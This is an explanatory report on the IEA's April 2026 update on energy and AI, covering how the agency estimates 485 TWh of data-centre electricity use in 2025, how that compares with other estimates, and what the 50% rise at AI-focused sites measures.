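# The IEA's April 2026 report on energy and AI: data-centre electricity use in 2025 and the outlook to 2030

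## The report and the terms needed to read it

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. It collects energy statistics, projects supply and demand, and advises governments, mainly those of its 32 member countries, which include the United States, Japan, Korea and most of western Europe. It studies artificial intelligence (AI) because of data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run most AI models. Data centres use a small part of the world's electricity, but the amount they use is growing much faster than total electricity use.

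On 16 April 2026 the IEA published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an update of its first special report on the subject, with Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh as lead authors. The report estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. World electricity demand grew by only 3% that year, according to the accompanying press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The report projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. Because data on the sector are patchy, as Spencer and Singh acknowledge, the 485 TWh figure comes from a model of server shipments rather than meter readings.

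### Contents, authors and reviewers

The report has eleven chapters in three parts, and each chapter addresses one question. The part on demand covers whether the IEA has changed its outlook, how far better efficiency can slow the growth, and whether developers are moving away from the places where data centres already cluster. The part on power supply is the longest, with chapters on the design of AI data centres, how operators buy electricity, on-site power plants, the reaction of financial markets, and electricity prices. The third part covers how AI may affect the energy sector, with chapters on the use of AI in running grids and plants, on robots and other "physical AI", and on the extra energy demand that would follow if AI raised economic growth. The annexes contain the method, the data tables and the definitions. Much of the detail on 2025, such as the split by type of data centre,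 is in the tables.

The earlier report, *Energy and AI*, which Spencer and Singh (2025) also led, came out in April 2025. It covered how much energy AI and data centres need, how the energy sector can supply it, and how AI might help that sector. The update keeps the earlier framework of four scenarios, and its central projection is close to the previous one. It also uses new evidence, in particular the figures that AI companies had begun to publish on the electricity used by a single request.

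Laura Cozzi, a director at the IEA, directed both reports, and Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon were lead authors of the data-centre demand analysis in both. That continuity makes the two sets of numbers easier to compare. It also means that largely the same team made the IEA's projections and the estimate of 2025 growth that the April 2026 report describes as in line with them.

The acknowledgements list 30 outside reviewers, including staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run some of the world's largest data centres, and of Nvidia, which designs many of the chips inside them. Other reviewers came from suppliers of power equipment, such as GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, and from PJM Interconnection, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Researchers from outside the big technology companies included Jonathan Koomey, who has published on data-centre electricity use since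 2007, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

Some of these reviewers produced evidence that the report uses. The IEA's model draws on studies by Koomey and by Jens Malmodin of Ericsson, another reviewer, and a chart of electricity use per AI task relies on measurements published by Hugging Face. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the review less independent than the long list of reviewers suggests. The technology companies hold the metered data that would settle much of the uncertainty, and Spencer and Singh call in their summary for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures" from the sector. The final text expresses the views of the IEA's secretariat, not necessarily those of its member countries.

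### Power and energy

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity, while terawatt-hours measure energy, the amount it draws over a period. A 1-kilowatt heater uses 1 kilowatt-hour of energy if it runs for an hour. News coverage often mixes up power and energy figures.

A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts and is the usual unit for the capacity of power plants and large groups of data centres. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours and suits the yearly use of a country or an industry. A year has 8,760 hours, so equipment that draws 1 GW without a break uses

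1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres had an installed capacity of 114 GW in 2025. If they had run at full power all year, they would have used about 1,000 TWh (114 GW × 8,760 hours). The IEA estimates that they actually used 485 TWh, an average draw of about 55 GW, or a little under half of installed capacity. The annex lists this share as a "capacity factor" of 48%; elsewhere the IEA uses "capacity utilisation" for the same kind of ratio, average demand divided by nameplate capacity. At 48%, a 1 GW site would use about 4.2 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full power.

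The word "capacity" can also be misread. The 114 GW covers only installed equipment, made up of 82 GW of computing equipment plus the cooling and other systems that serve it. It excludes racks that are still empty. A data centre's maximum designed capacity, which is what the building could support once full, is often higher. A developer announcing the size of a site may mean that larger number, which the site may take years to reach.

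### What a data centre contains

Servers, the computers that process data, account for about 60% of the electricity used in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report. Storage systems take about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines take up to 5%. Together these make up the information technology (IT) equipment. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which cooling systems have to remove. Cooling takes about 7% of the total in an efficient data centre of the largest kind and over 30% in an inefficient one. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages and are seldom used.

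The IEA's total covers only electricity used inside data centres. It excludes electricity used by the networks that carry data between data centres and users, including mobile phone towers, and by AI models that run on a phone or in a car.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures how much electricity a facility needs beyond its computing:

PUE = total electricity use ÷ electricity use of the IT equipment.

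The minimum PUE is 1.0, which means that all the electricity goes to the IT equipment. The IEA estimates that IT equipment used 352 TWh of the 485 TWh data centres consumed in 2025, which gives a PUE of 1.38. The other 133 TWh went to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts this overhead by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 kWh for each kWh used by IT equipment, and cuts total electricity use by a quarter for the same IT load.

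PUE can mislead. It doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so a hall of idle servers can score well. Because it is a ratio, it can also get worse as a site saves electricity. A data centre whose computers use 100 units of electricity and whose overhead uses 20 has a PUE of 1.2. If more efficient chips cut the computers' use to 80 units while the overhead stays the same, the total falls from 120 to 100, but the PUE rises to 1.25.

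### Types of data centre

The IEA sorts data centres into three types by who runs them and for whom. The figures below are 2025 estimates from the annex by Spencer and Singh.

| Type | Operator | Installed capacity | Electricity use | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | The largest technology companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 44 GW | 200 TWh | 1.13 |
| Colocation and service provider | Firms that rent out space for customers' computers, or space and computers together | 41 GW | 170 TWh | 1.49 |
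| Enterprise | Businesses and institutions, for their own use | 29 GW | 115 TWh | 1.89 |
| All | | 114 GW | 485 TWh | 1.38 |

PUE varies enough between types of data centre that their shares of electricity use differ substantially from their shares of computing. Hyperscale sites used 41% of the electricity but did half of the computing, if the electricity that reaches IT equipment is a fair measure of computing. Enterprise sites used 24% of the electricity but only 17% of what reached IT equipment. The report's PUE figures for enterprise sites are not quite consistent. The efficiency chapter gives 1.5 to 1.7 for older and enterprise sites, while a table in the report gives an enterprise average of 1.89.

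Separately from the three types, the IEA calls a data centre "AI-focused" if it has large numbers of servers that contain accelerators. An accelerator is a chip that carries out many calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Accelerators suit AI models because the models' calculations are largely the same simple operations repeated across huge tables of numbers. A server with accelerators is called an accelerated server, while a conventional server relies only on central processing units, the general-purpose chips that also run ordinary computers.

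Accelerator use corresponds closely but not exactly to AI use, since scientists also run large simulations on accelerated servers. AI is also only one of data centres' workloads, as the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* points out. Much of their work, such as hosting websites and storing files, has nothing to do with AI. The 485 TWh is therefore an estimate for data centres as a whole, and headlines that present it as AI's electricity use overstate AI's share.

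AI work consists of training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until it performs a task well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question someone asks a chatbot. Inference continues after training ends, and its electricity use rises as people use the model more or give it harder work. Spencer and Singh write that the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively from training to inference", but they give no figures for the split.

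### The share of the world's electricity

Data centres account for 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption in 2025 in one chapter of the report, and around 1.7% of demand in another. The report does not explain the difference, but the two shares are consistent with two ways of counting the world total.

The IEA's definition of electricity demand excludes grid losses and the electricity that power plants use themselves. Counted this way, the world consumed 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), and data centres' 485 TWh was 1.7% of that. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives a larger total from the think-tank Ember, 31,779 TWh, which would make the share 1.5%. Ember's figure is probably close to everything that power plants generated. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in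 2025* supports this reading because it puts solar power at nearly 2,700 TWh and just over 8% of generation, which implies a world total above 30,000 TWh.

The 1.7% figure is the better comparison because it compares the 485 TWh that reaches data centres with the electricity that reaches all customers.

Uncertainty about data centres' electricity use matters far more than the choice of world total. Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly review of energy statistics, put this use at 788 TWh in 2025. That is over 60% more than the IEA's estimate for the same year. Evans and Nam give it as 2% of world demand, but it would be nearly 2.5% of Ember's total.

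According to the IEA, data centres' electricity use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, roughly 9% of the increase of around 800 TWh in world demand. Industry, household appliances and other commercial buildings accounted for most of the increase. The IEA projects that data centres will make up around 3% of world demand by 2030. Its 2025 report had almost the same projection for that year, and ERRA's *IEA Report*, a notice from an association of energy regulators, described the projected amount as slightly more than all the electricity Japan uses.

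Data centres are geographically concentrated, so world averages are a poor guide to their effect on any one grid. The United States accounted for 224 of the 485 TWh, and data centres made up about half of the growth in its electricity demand in 2025. Spencer and Singh put data centres' share of electricity demand as high as 20% to 30% in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster.

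## How the IEA arrives at 485 TWh for 2025

Electricity statistics rarely have a separate category for data centres. Ireland is one of the few countries with a metered national total, but its statistics office, the CSO, still has to work out which customers are data centres. It searches for the names of known operators, reads industry reports and looks into customers with very high consumption. In July 2026 it reported that data centres used 7.663 TWh in 2025, which was 10% more than in 2024 and 23% of all metered electricity.

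Nobody has a worldwide count of the electricity data centres use, so the IEA estimates how many machines they contain, how much power those machines draw and how much extra electricity the buildings need. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre in California, developed this "bottom-up" approach over the past two decades, and the IEA explains its own version in the report's first annex.

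### From shipments to installed machines

The main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, which the IEA takes from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. The IEA cross-checks these figures against data from two other commercial firms, Omdia and SemiAnalysis, the academic literature, and work by the Borderstep Institute in Germany.

Electricity use depends on all the servers in operation, including those from earlier years, so the model also needs an assumption about how long servers last. The annex has no formula for this step, but the Berkeley laboratory's latest report does. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate the stock as follows:

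installed servers this year = installed servers last year + shipments this year − retirements this year.

The calculation assumes that servers retire after a fixed lifetime. If that lifetime is five years, servers shipped in 2020 retire in 2025. Smith and colleagues assume a lifetime of five years for servers with accelerators and 5.7 years for others. When they cut the lifetime of servers with accelerators to four years and left shipments unchanged, their projection of US data-centre electricity use in 2030 fell by 9%.

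The IEA estimates storage from published figures on hard-disk shipments and a US estimate of the split between hard disks and solid-state drives. It estimates network equipment from the number of connection ports on servers, except for very fast InfiniBand-type links, which it bases on the number of accelerated servers alone.

### From machines to electricity

A server that is switched on but doing nothing useful still draws a good deal of power. The IEA allows for this with its first equation:

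server use = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power.

Maximum power here is the most a server draws in operation, which can be less than the rated power on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Idle power is what it draws when not processing useful tasks. Utilisation is the average share of its computing capability in use. The result is an average power in watts.

For example, a server with a maximum power of 500 watts, an idle power of 150 watts and a utilisation of 20% draws an average of (500 − 150) × 0.2 + 150 = 220 watts, or about 1,930 kWh over a year. It draws 44% of its maximum power while doing a fifth of the work it could do. If utilisation doubles to 40%, average power rises by only about a third, to 290 watts. These proportions are realistic for ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues set idle power at no less than 30% of the maximum and assume that utilisation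 in enterprise data centres will reach 20% by 2030.

There is less evidence for AI servers. Smith and colleagues put their idle power at 20% of rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer confirmed that ratio. Other industry experts thought it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so they respond quickly.

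Utilisation is just as uncertain. The laboratory's previous report, from 2024, assumed 80% for training and 40% for inference, with almost no measured data to check either figure. Experts have since told the laboratory that inference servers are much less busy than that, because operators need enough of them to meet peak demand. Smith and colleagues therefore lowered the inference figure to the level of ordinary enterprise servers. When they raised idle power and inference utilisation by ten percentage points each, projected US electricity use in 2030 rose by 21%, more than in any of their other single tests.

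The IEA cites the 2024 report for the server lifetimes, power consumption, idle power and utilisation behind its 485 TWh estimate. The laboratory has since revised some of those values.

The IEA models storage and network equipment more simply, holding storage utilisation constant and assuming that network equipment always runs at 100%.

### From computing equipment to whole buildings

The second equation adds the electricity that cooling, lighting and power supply use. For each region, the IEA calculates

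data-centre use = sum over the three types of (servers + storage + network) × PUE.

With the world figures for 2025, in TWh, this gives:

- hyperscale: 177 × 1.13 = 200
- colocation and service provider: 114 × 1.49 = 170
- enterprise: 61 × 1.89 = 115

The sum is 485 TWh. The PUE values come from a 2022 study by Lei and Masanet, which estimated them by type of data centre and by climate, since hot places need more cooling. To estimate how PUE has changed over time, the IEA uses the improvements Google reports for its own sites. Google is one of the more efficient operators, so its progress may not be representative of ageing company server rooms.

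The IEA estimates the world's stock of equipment first and then divides it among regions. It bases the split mainly on IDC's regional breakdown and adds detail from market revenues, databases of data-centre projects and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. Errors in the split mostly assign electricity to the wrong region. They also change the world total slightly, mainly because PUE differs between regions (1.30 in the United States in 2025, 1.47 in China).

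### Two checks on the arithmetic

The total can be rebuilt from the annex tables in two ways:

352 TWh of computing equipment × PUE of 1.38 = 486 TWh

114 GW × 8,760 hours × capacity factor of 48% = 479 TWh.

Both results match 485 TWh within rounding error; a capacity factor of 48.5%, for example, would give 484 TWh. But the checks can only catch arithmetic errors. All the inputs come from the same model, so the results would still match if the shipment data or the utilisation rates were wrong.

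The capacity factor follows largely from the assumptions about idle power and utilisation, not from measurement. It was 52% for hyperscale sites, 47% for colocation and 45% for enterprise. It varied little by region, from 45% in Africa and the Middle East to 50% in the United States, probably in part because the IEA applies the same operating assumptions everywhere. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of around 50% for US data centres' use of their grid connections, which they describe as not well documented. That percentage measures something different from the capacity factor, because a connection is often sized with a large margin.

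### The estimates by type and region

The IEA gives the following figures for electricity use by type of data centre.

| Type (TWh) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 148 | 166 | 200 | 34 (20%) |
| Colocation and service provider | 112 | 144 | 170 | 26 (18%) |
| Enterprise | 100 | 106 | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| All | 360 | 416 | 485 | 69 (17%) |

Hyperscale sites accounted for half of the growth in 2025. Electricity use by computing equipment rose by 19%, from 295 to 352 TWh. The total rose more slowly because average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38. At the 2024 average, the same equipment would have brought the total to about 496 TWh, so in the model, better buildings and a shift towards more efficient types of data centre saved about 11 TWh. Much of that saving is assumed, given the source of the PUE trend.

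In the regional breakdown below, the last row and the row for the rest of Asia Pacific are differences between the IEA's published totals.

| Region (TWh) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 183 | 224 | 41 (22%) |
| China | 84 | 102 | 117 | 15 (15%) |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 44 | 48 | 56 | 8 (17%) |
| Europe | 66 | 68 | 72 | 4 (6%) |
| Rest of the world | 12 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
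| World | 360 | 416 | 485 | 69 (17%) |

The United States accounted for 59% of the 69 TWh of growth, and China for 22%. US growth rose from 29 TWh in 2024 to 41 TWh in 2025, while Chinese growth fell from 18 to 15 TWh. Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America each used less than 2 TWh for data centres, and together they used less than Ireland.

### Weak points in the inputs

Shipment data are commercial products, so outsiders can't easily check them. The Berkeley laboratory has obtained several releases from IDC and Omdia, so Smith and colleagues could compare each release with the one before. Forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, partly because IDC changed its counting unit. Later releases also reported fewer GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024, which was one of the main reasons the laboratory lowered its estimates of past electricity use.

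Part of the difficulty is that, besides counting chips, analysts estimate sales revenue and divide it by a modelled average price. This works worst for the chips that companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves, because these companies rarely disclose how many they install. IDC and Omdia still disagree about the number of such chips, possibly because Omdia includes some that are unrelated to AI.

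The IDC dataset that the IEA cites dates from 2024, so its 2025 shipment figures were forecasts. The IEA also used Omdia data from 2025 and 2026, which should have allowed it to catch any large error, but 485 TWh is still an early estimate. Smith and colleagues, whose main shipment data run to the third quarter of 2025, treat 2024 as the last historical year.

The IEA applies US estimates of server lifetimes, power draw, idle ratios, utilisation and the mix of storage drives to the whole world, and the effect of this is harder to assess. The estimates are appropriate for the US, which accounts for nearly half of the world total. Operators elsewhere may keep old servers for longer or run them at different loads, which could make the IEA's figure too high or too low.

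Operators' own reports would be the best check on the model, but few are available. The IEA found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of its estimate for all data centres. That figure is partly inferred, because the IEA derived Amazon's share from its reported water use, presumably by assuming a certain amount of water per kilowatt-hour. None of the four had reported its 2025 electricity use when the IEA wrote its report, so company data could not confirm that year's growth.

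The 2024 company figures fit the model only loosely. According to the IEA, the four companies' electricity use grew by 20% that year, or about 18 TWh. The model shows the same increase for all hyperscale sites worldwide, from 148 to 166 TWh. Taken literally, this would leave no growth for other hyperscale operators, including those in China. The four companies may have used part of their 110 TWh in rented buildings, which the IEA would count as colocation, and this could explain the mismatch. In the model, hyperscale and colocation use together rose by 19%, close to the companies' 20%.

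### Other estimates for the United States

The United States has the most estimates to compare. Smith and colleagues estimate that its data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, 5% above the IEA's 183 TWh. They expect use to grow by 22% in 2025, the same rate as the IEA's, which implies about 234 TWh, compared with the IEA's 224 TWh.

The two US totals for 2024 are closer than the estimates behind them. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.45, while the IEA's figure is 1.32. Dividing Smith and colleagues' total of 192 TWh by 1.45 gives about 132 TWh for computing equipment, compared with 139 TWh in the IEA's tables. The IEA therefore attributes slightly more electricity to computing and much less to overhead, and these differences partly cancel out. With a PUE of 1.45, the IEA's total would have been about 202 TWh.

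The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA took its method and many of its inputs from the Berkeley laboratory, and both rely on data from IDC and Omdia. An error in the shared method or data would affect both totals.

EPRI, a research institute that works closely with electricity companies, provides a better test. In its 2026 study *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues started from state-level data on data-centre capacity in operation, under construction and announced. They estimated 177 to 192 TWh for 2024, a range that includes the IEA's figure. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) describes the institute's projections as broadly consistent with those in the laboratory's 2024 report, even though EPRI starts from building projects and the laboratory from equipment shipments.

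The match is not perfect, because EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining, while Smith and colleagues exclude it and the IEA's method has no entry for mining machines. Without mining, EPRI's range would be somewhat lower. EPRI also reports 35 to 44 GW of nominal capacity for computing equipment in 2024, compared with the IEA's 31 GW. The IEA's lower figure is expected, since it leaves out empty racks. Two different methods support a US total between 175 and 200 TWh for 2024.

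Two organisations have higher figures than the IEA for US data-centre electricity use in 2025. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the International Data Center Authority, a think-tank, puts it at 256 TWh. *Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy) reports an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh. This second figure is 40% above the IEA's estimate, and would be consistent with EPRI's range for 2024 only if use had grown by more than 60% in one year.

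### Other estimates for the world

Estimates for the whole world differ much more. The lowest recent one, from the research firm Gartner (2026), puts data centres' use at 447 TWh in 2025, 8% below the IEA's figure. The Energy Institute's estimate is much higher, at 788 TWh. Grama (2025) reports an even higher figure, 860 TWh, from 451 Research, a unit of the financial data company S&P Global. That figure was a November 2025 forecast for the firm's low-end scenario.

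The regional figures help show where the estimates disagree. The Energy Institute figures for China and Europe are calculated from the shares of 26% and 18% in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), a publication of the Bank of Finland's research institute.

| 2025 (TWh) | IEA | Energy Institute | 451 Research | International Data Center Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 | 788 | 860 | – |
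| North America | 229 | – | 386 | – |
| United States | 224 | 313 | – | 256 |
| Europe | 72 | 142 | 145 | – |
| Asia Pacific | 173 | – | 267 | – |
| China | 117 | 205 | – | 74 |

The gap between the IEA's and the Energy Institute's estimates is proportionally smallest in the United States, where data are best. The Energy Institute's figure for Europe is about twice the IEA's, and the highest of the three estimates for China is almost three times the lowest. Most of the 303 TWh difference between the two world totals therefore lies outside the United States.

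Differences in scope explain some of the gap. Grama writes that estimates of data-centre demand typically include cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's model does not cover. But mining can't explain the whole gap in North America. EPRI's US estimate for 2024 also includes mining and is at most 192 TWh, half of 451 Research's 2025 figure for North America.

The remaining difference must come from how much equipment the organisations count and how hard they think it runs. The 114 GW in the IEA's model would have to run at an average of 79% of full power to use 788 TWh, and at 86% to use 860 TWh. Both rates look too high. Grama notes that data-centre operators have historically requested more power capacity than they need. An estimate based on contracted capacity will therefore be too high unless it corrects for this. The IEA starts from shipments instead, so its estimate will be too low if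 the trackers miss equipment, such as chips a company designs for its own use.

Sources agree more closely on the growth rate of data-centre electricity use than on its level. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and Storrow reports the same percentage from the International Data Center Authority. Evans and Nam cite an Energy Institute figure of a 130 TWh increase, which works out at 20%.

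## What the 50% rise in AI-focused data centres measures

The 17% growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 combines rapid growth at AI-focused data centres with much slower growth at the rest. In the executive summary of its April 2026 report, the IEA estimates that use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. In its press release, the IEA wrote only that their demand "climbed even faster" than the total.

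News coverage often presented these findings as figures for AI itself. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, described the projected tripling at AI-focused data centres as a tripling of "AI-specific demand". BusinessGreen's *IEA* gave the 50% correctly in its headline, but the line below it said energy use "from AI" would double by 2030. The IEA projected that doubling for all data centres.

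### What counts as AI-focused

The IEA counts a data centre as AI-focused if it contains "large numbers" of accelerated servers, regardless of what they are used for. It does not specify a minimum number.

A good deal of AI work therefore falls outside the AI-focused category. Search engines, recommendation systems and customer-support tools all use AI models, and companies can run them in an ordinary data centre on few or no accelerators. The IEA expects many operators to choose hybrid sites, with some halls for AI and others for traditional computing, but doesn't explain how it classifies them. AI-focused sites also contain storage, conventional servers and sometimes accelerators that run scientific simulations. If the category covers whole buildings, all of this equipment counts towards the 50%.

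Electricity use at AI-focused data centres can therefore grow faster or slower than AI's total electricity use. Suppose AI uses 100 TWh in AI-focused data centres and 40 TWh elsewhere. A year later, the AI-focused sites use 150 TWh, a rise of 50%, but 10 TWh of that is for work that companies have moved from ordinary data centres. AI's total has then risen from 140 to 180 TWh, or by 29%. If no work had moved, and AI-focused sites had still reached 150 TWh while AI use elsewhere doubled to 80 TWh, the total would have risen by 64%.

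The IEA's split may be between types of server rather than between buildings. Its model counts servers and sorts them by type of operator, without tracking individual sites, and the legend of the chart that separates AI-focused from conventional use appears to be headed "Server type". The figure for AI-focused data centres may therefore be the electricity used by accelerated servers, plus their share of cooling and other overhead. If so, hybrid sites would not distort the figure, but it would still leave out AI work on conventional servers.

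The IEA's 2025 report split electricity use by server type and projected that it would grow 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for conventional ones. Those rates are averages for 2024 to 2030 and may cover a narrower set of equipment, so they aren't directly comparable with the 50% rise for AI-focused data centres.

### The level behind the percentage

The IEA's data tables have no row for AI-focused data centres, and its chart does not label the 2025 value, but other published figures allow a reasonable estimate.

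The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That puts the 2025 figure below 155 TWh. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation of the report for the IEA, showed the same split with two labels, "3X" and "+40%". They appear to give the growth of AI-focused and conventional use from 2025 to 2030. If so, the 2025 level follows in three steps:

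- conventional use in 2030: 945 − 465 = 480 TWh
- conventional use in 2025: 480 ÷ 1.4 = 343 TWh
- AI-focused use in 2025: 485 − 343 = 142 TWh.

Dividing 142 TWh by 1.5 gives about 95 TWh for 2024. In the table below, the IEA's own figures are the 465 TWh, the 50% and everything in the bottom row. The rest are inferred.

| TWh | 2024 | 2025 | Increase in 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 95 | 142 | 47 (50%) | 465 |
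| Conventional | 321 | 343 | 22 (7%) | 480 |
| All | 416 | 485 | 69 (17%) | 945 |

The "+40%" is the weakest input because it is probably rounded. If the true figure is between 35% and 45%, AI-focused data centres used between 129 and 154 TWh in 2025. They accounted for 43 to 51 TWh of the year's growth, and use by conventional data centres rose by 6% to 8%.

On these figures, AI-focused sites used less than a third of data centres' electricity in 2025 but accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. Electricity use at conventional data centres grew about twice as fast as world electricity demand, so the sector's use would have risen without an AI boom, though much more slowly. The IEA projects that the two groups will use nearly equal amounts of electricity by 2030, as Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* also points out.

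### Construction at 21 large sites

The IEA's most direct evidence of growth in AI-focused capacity comes from a geospatial study of 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. The IEA estimates that each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households once complete.

The IEA measured the finished floor space at each site and used it to estimate installed capacity. Both tripled within 18 months, and the total estimated capacity of the 21 sites passed 6 GW. A finished hall may still lack servers or a grid connection, so 6 GW is better read as the capacity the buildings could hold than as the capacity that was running.

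Tripling in 18 months means doubling about every 11 months, far faster than growth of 50% a year. Much of the difference comes from the choice of sites. The study covers giant projects that were mostly empty land a few years ago, whereas the 50% figure also covers older AI-focused data centres, which have less room to expand. The IEA's executive summary reports a tripling for "AI factories" in general, apparently based on these 21 American sites.

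The sites are also too small to explain most of the growth in electricity use. They added about 4 GW over the 18 months. That capacity would use about 18 TWh if it ran throughout 2025 at 50%, the IEA's average for US data centres. Even at full power it would use 35 TWh, less than the roughly 47 TWh that AI-focused data centres added worldwide. Smaller sites, sites in other countries and new equipment in existing buildings must have accounted for the rest.

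A larger survey supports that reading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, identifies data centres from satellite images and permit records. According to its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. Epoch AI also found that the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is close to the pace at the IEA's 21 sites, and both figures describe the top end of the market.

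An AI data centre could in principle be far from its users, but 19 of the 21 sites in the study are within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. The IEA concludes that large AI data centres can be located more freely than traditional ones but still cluster near urban areas. This is a loose definition of "near", since 65 km is about an hour's drive and a city of 100,000 is not large. Still, the finding shows that developers are not mainly building in remote places, away from grids that already serve many customers. The IEA expects many of the finished data centres to use far more power than the nearby city.

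### Growth in the use of AI

The IEA acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. It instead cites figures from major model providers, which reported that their active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold in a year.

It also charts traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Kauf's version of the chart runs from April 2025 to April 2026, and its scale goes up to eight times the starting level, which suggests that traffic grew several-fold. But OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers, who may have adopted new uses such as AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) sooner than the public did.

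All these indicators grew much faster than electricity use, and none converts easily into kilowatt-hours. A new user may ask only one question a week. Revenue rises when customers move to a more expensive subscription, whether or not they use it more. The electricity needed for a given task has also been falling quickly. Training uses electricity before a model has any users, and technology companies also use it to run accelerators for their own advertising and recommendation systems.

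The best-known AI companies are also unrepresentative of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic have been adding computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and it estimated a further tripling, to 1.9 GW, by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. User and revenue figures from such companies are good evidence that demand rose steeply, but they probably overstate how fast AI's total electricity use grew.

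### Independent estimates of AI's power demand

Outside researchers can't get AI's electricity use from company reports, so they estimate it starting with the chips. De Vries-Gao points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators' environmental reports don't separate AI from other work, and often don't give enough information to work out even the totals for data centres.

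Alex de Vries-Gao, a doctoral researcher at VU Amsterdam, based his estimate on a manufacturing bottleneck. High-end accelerators need a process called CoWoS, which packages a processor closely together with its memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has limited capacity for it. w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’* describes this capacity as central to the method because it limits how many accelerators companies can produce. In *Artificial intelligence*, de Vries-Gao (2025) used analysts' supply-chain estimates, earnings-call transcripts and device specifications to work out the number of chips from the packaging capacity, and then their electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *AI surpasses 2024 Bitcoin mining in energy usage* (2025) reports his estimate that power demand could reach 23 GW in 2025.

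Epoch AI instead started with quarterly sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from the start of 2022, taken mostly from financial documents. It multiplied the number of each chip by its rated power, then multiplied the sum by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. The result was about 30 GW for all chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated part of the last quarter and left out smaller chip makers such as Cerebras, which it doesn't expect to matter much.

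The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a much lower power requirement, over 10 GW, from the same sales data. That figure seems to cover only the chips, since dividing 30 GW by the 2.5 multiplier gives 12 GW. Epoch AI derived the multiplier from one recent Nvidia system, and it may fit older servers less well.

The two estimates and the IEA's implied figure measure different things:

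| Source | What the figure measures | Power | Electricity if sustained for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (inferred) | Average draw of AI-focused data centres during 2025 | 16 GW | 142 TWh |
| de Vries-Gao | Power demand that AI systems could reach in 2025 | 23 GW | 201 TWh |
| Epoch AI | Power needed to run all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load | 30 GW | 263 TWh |

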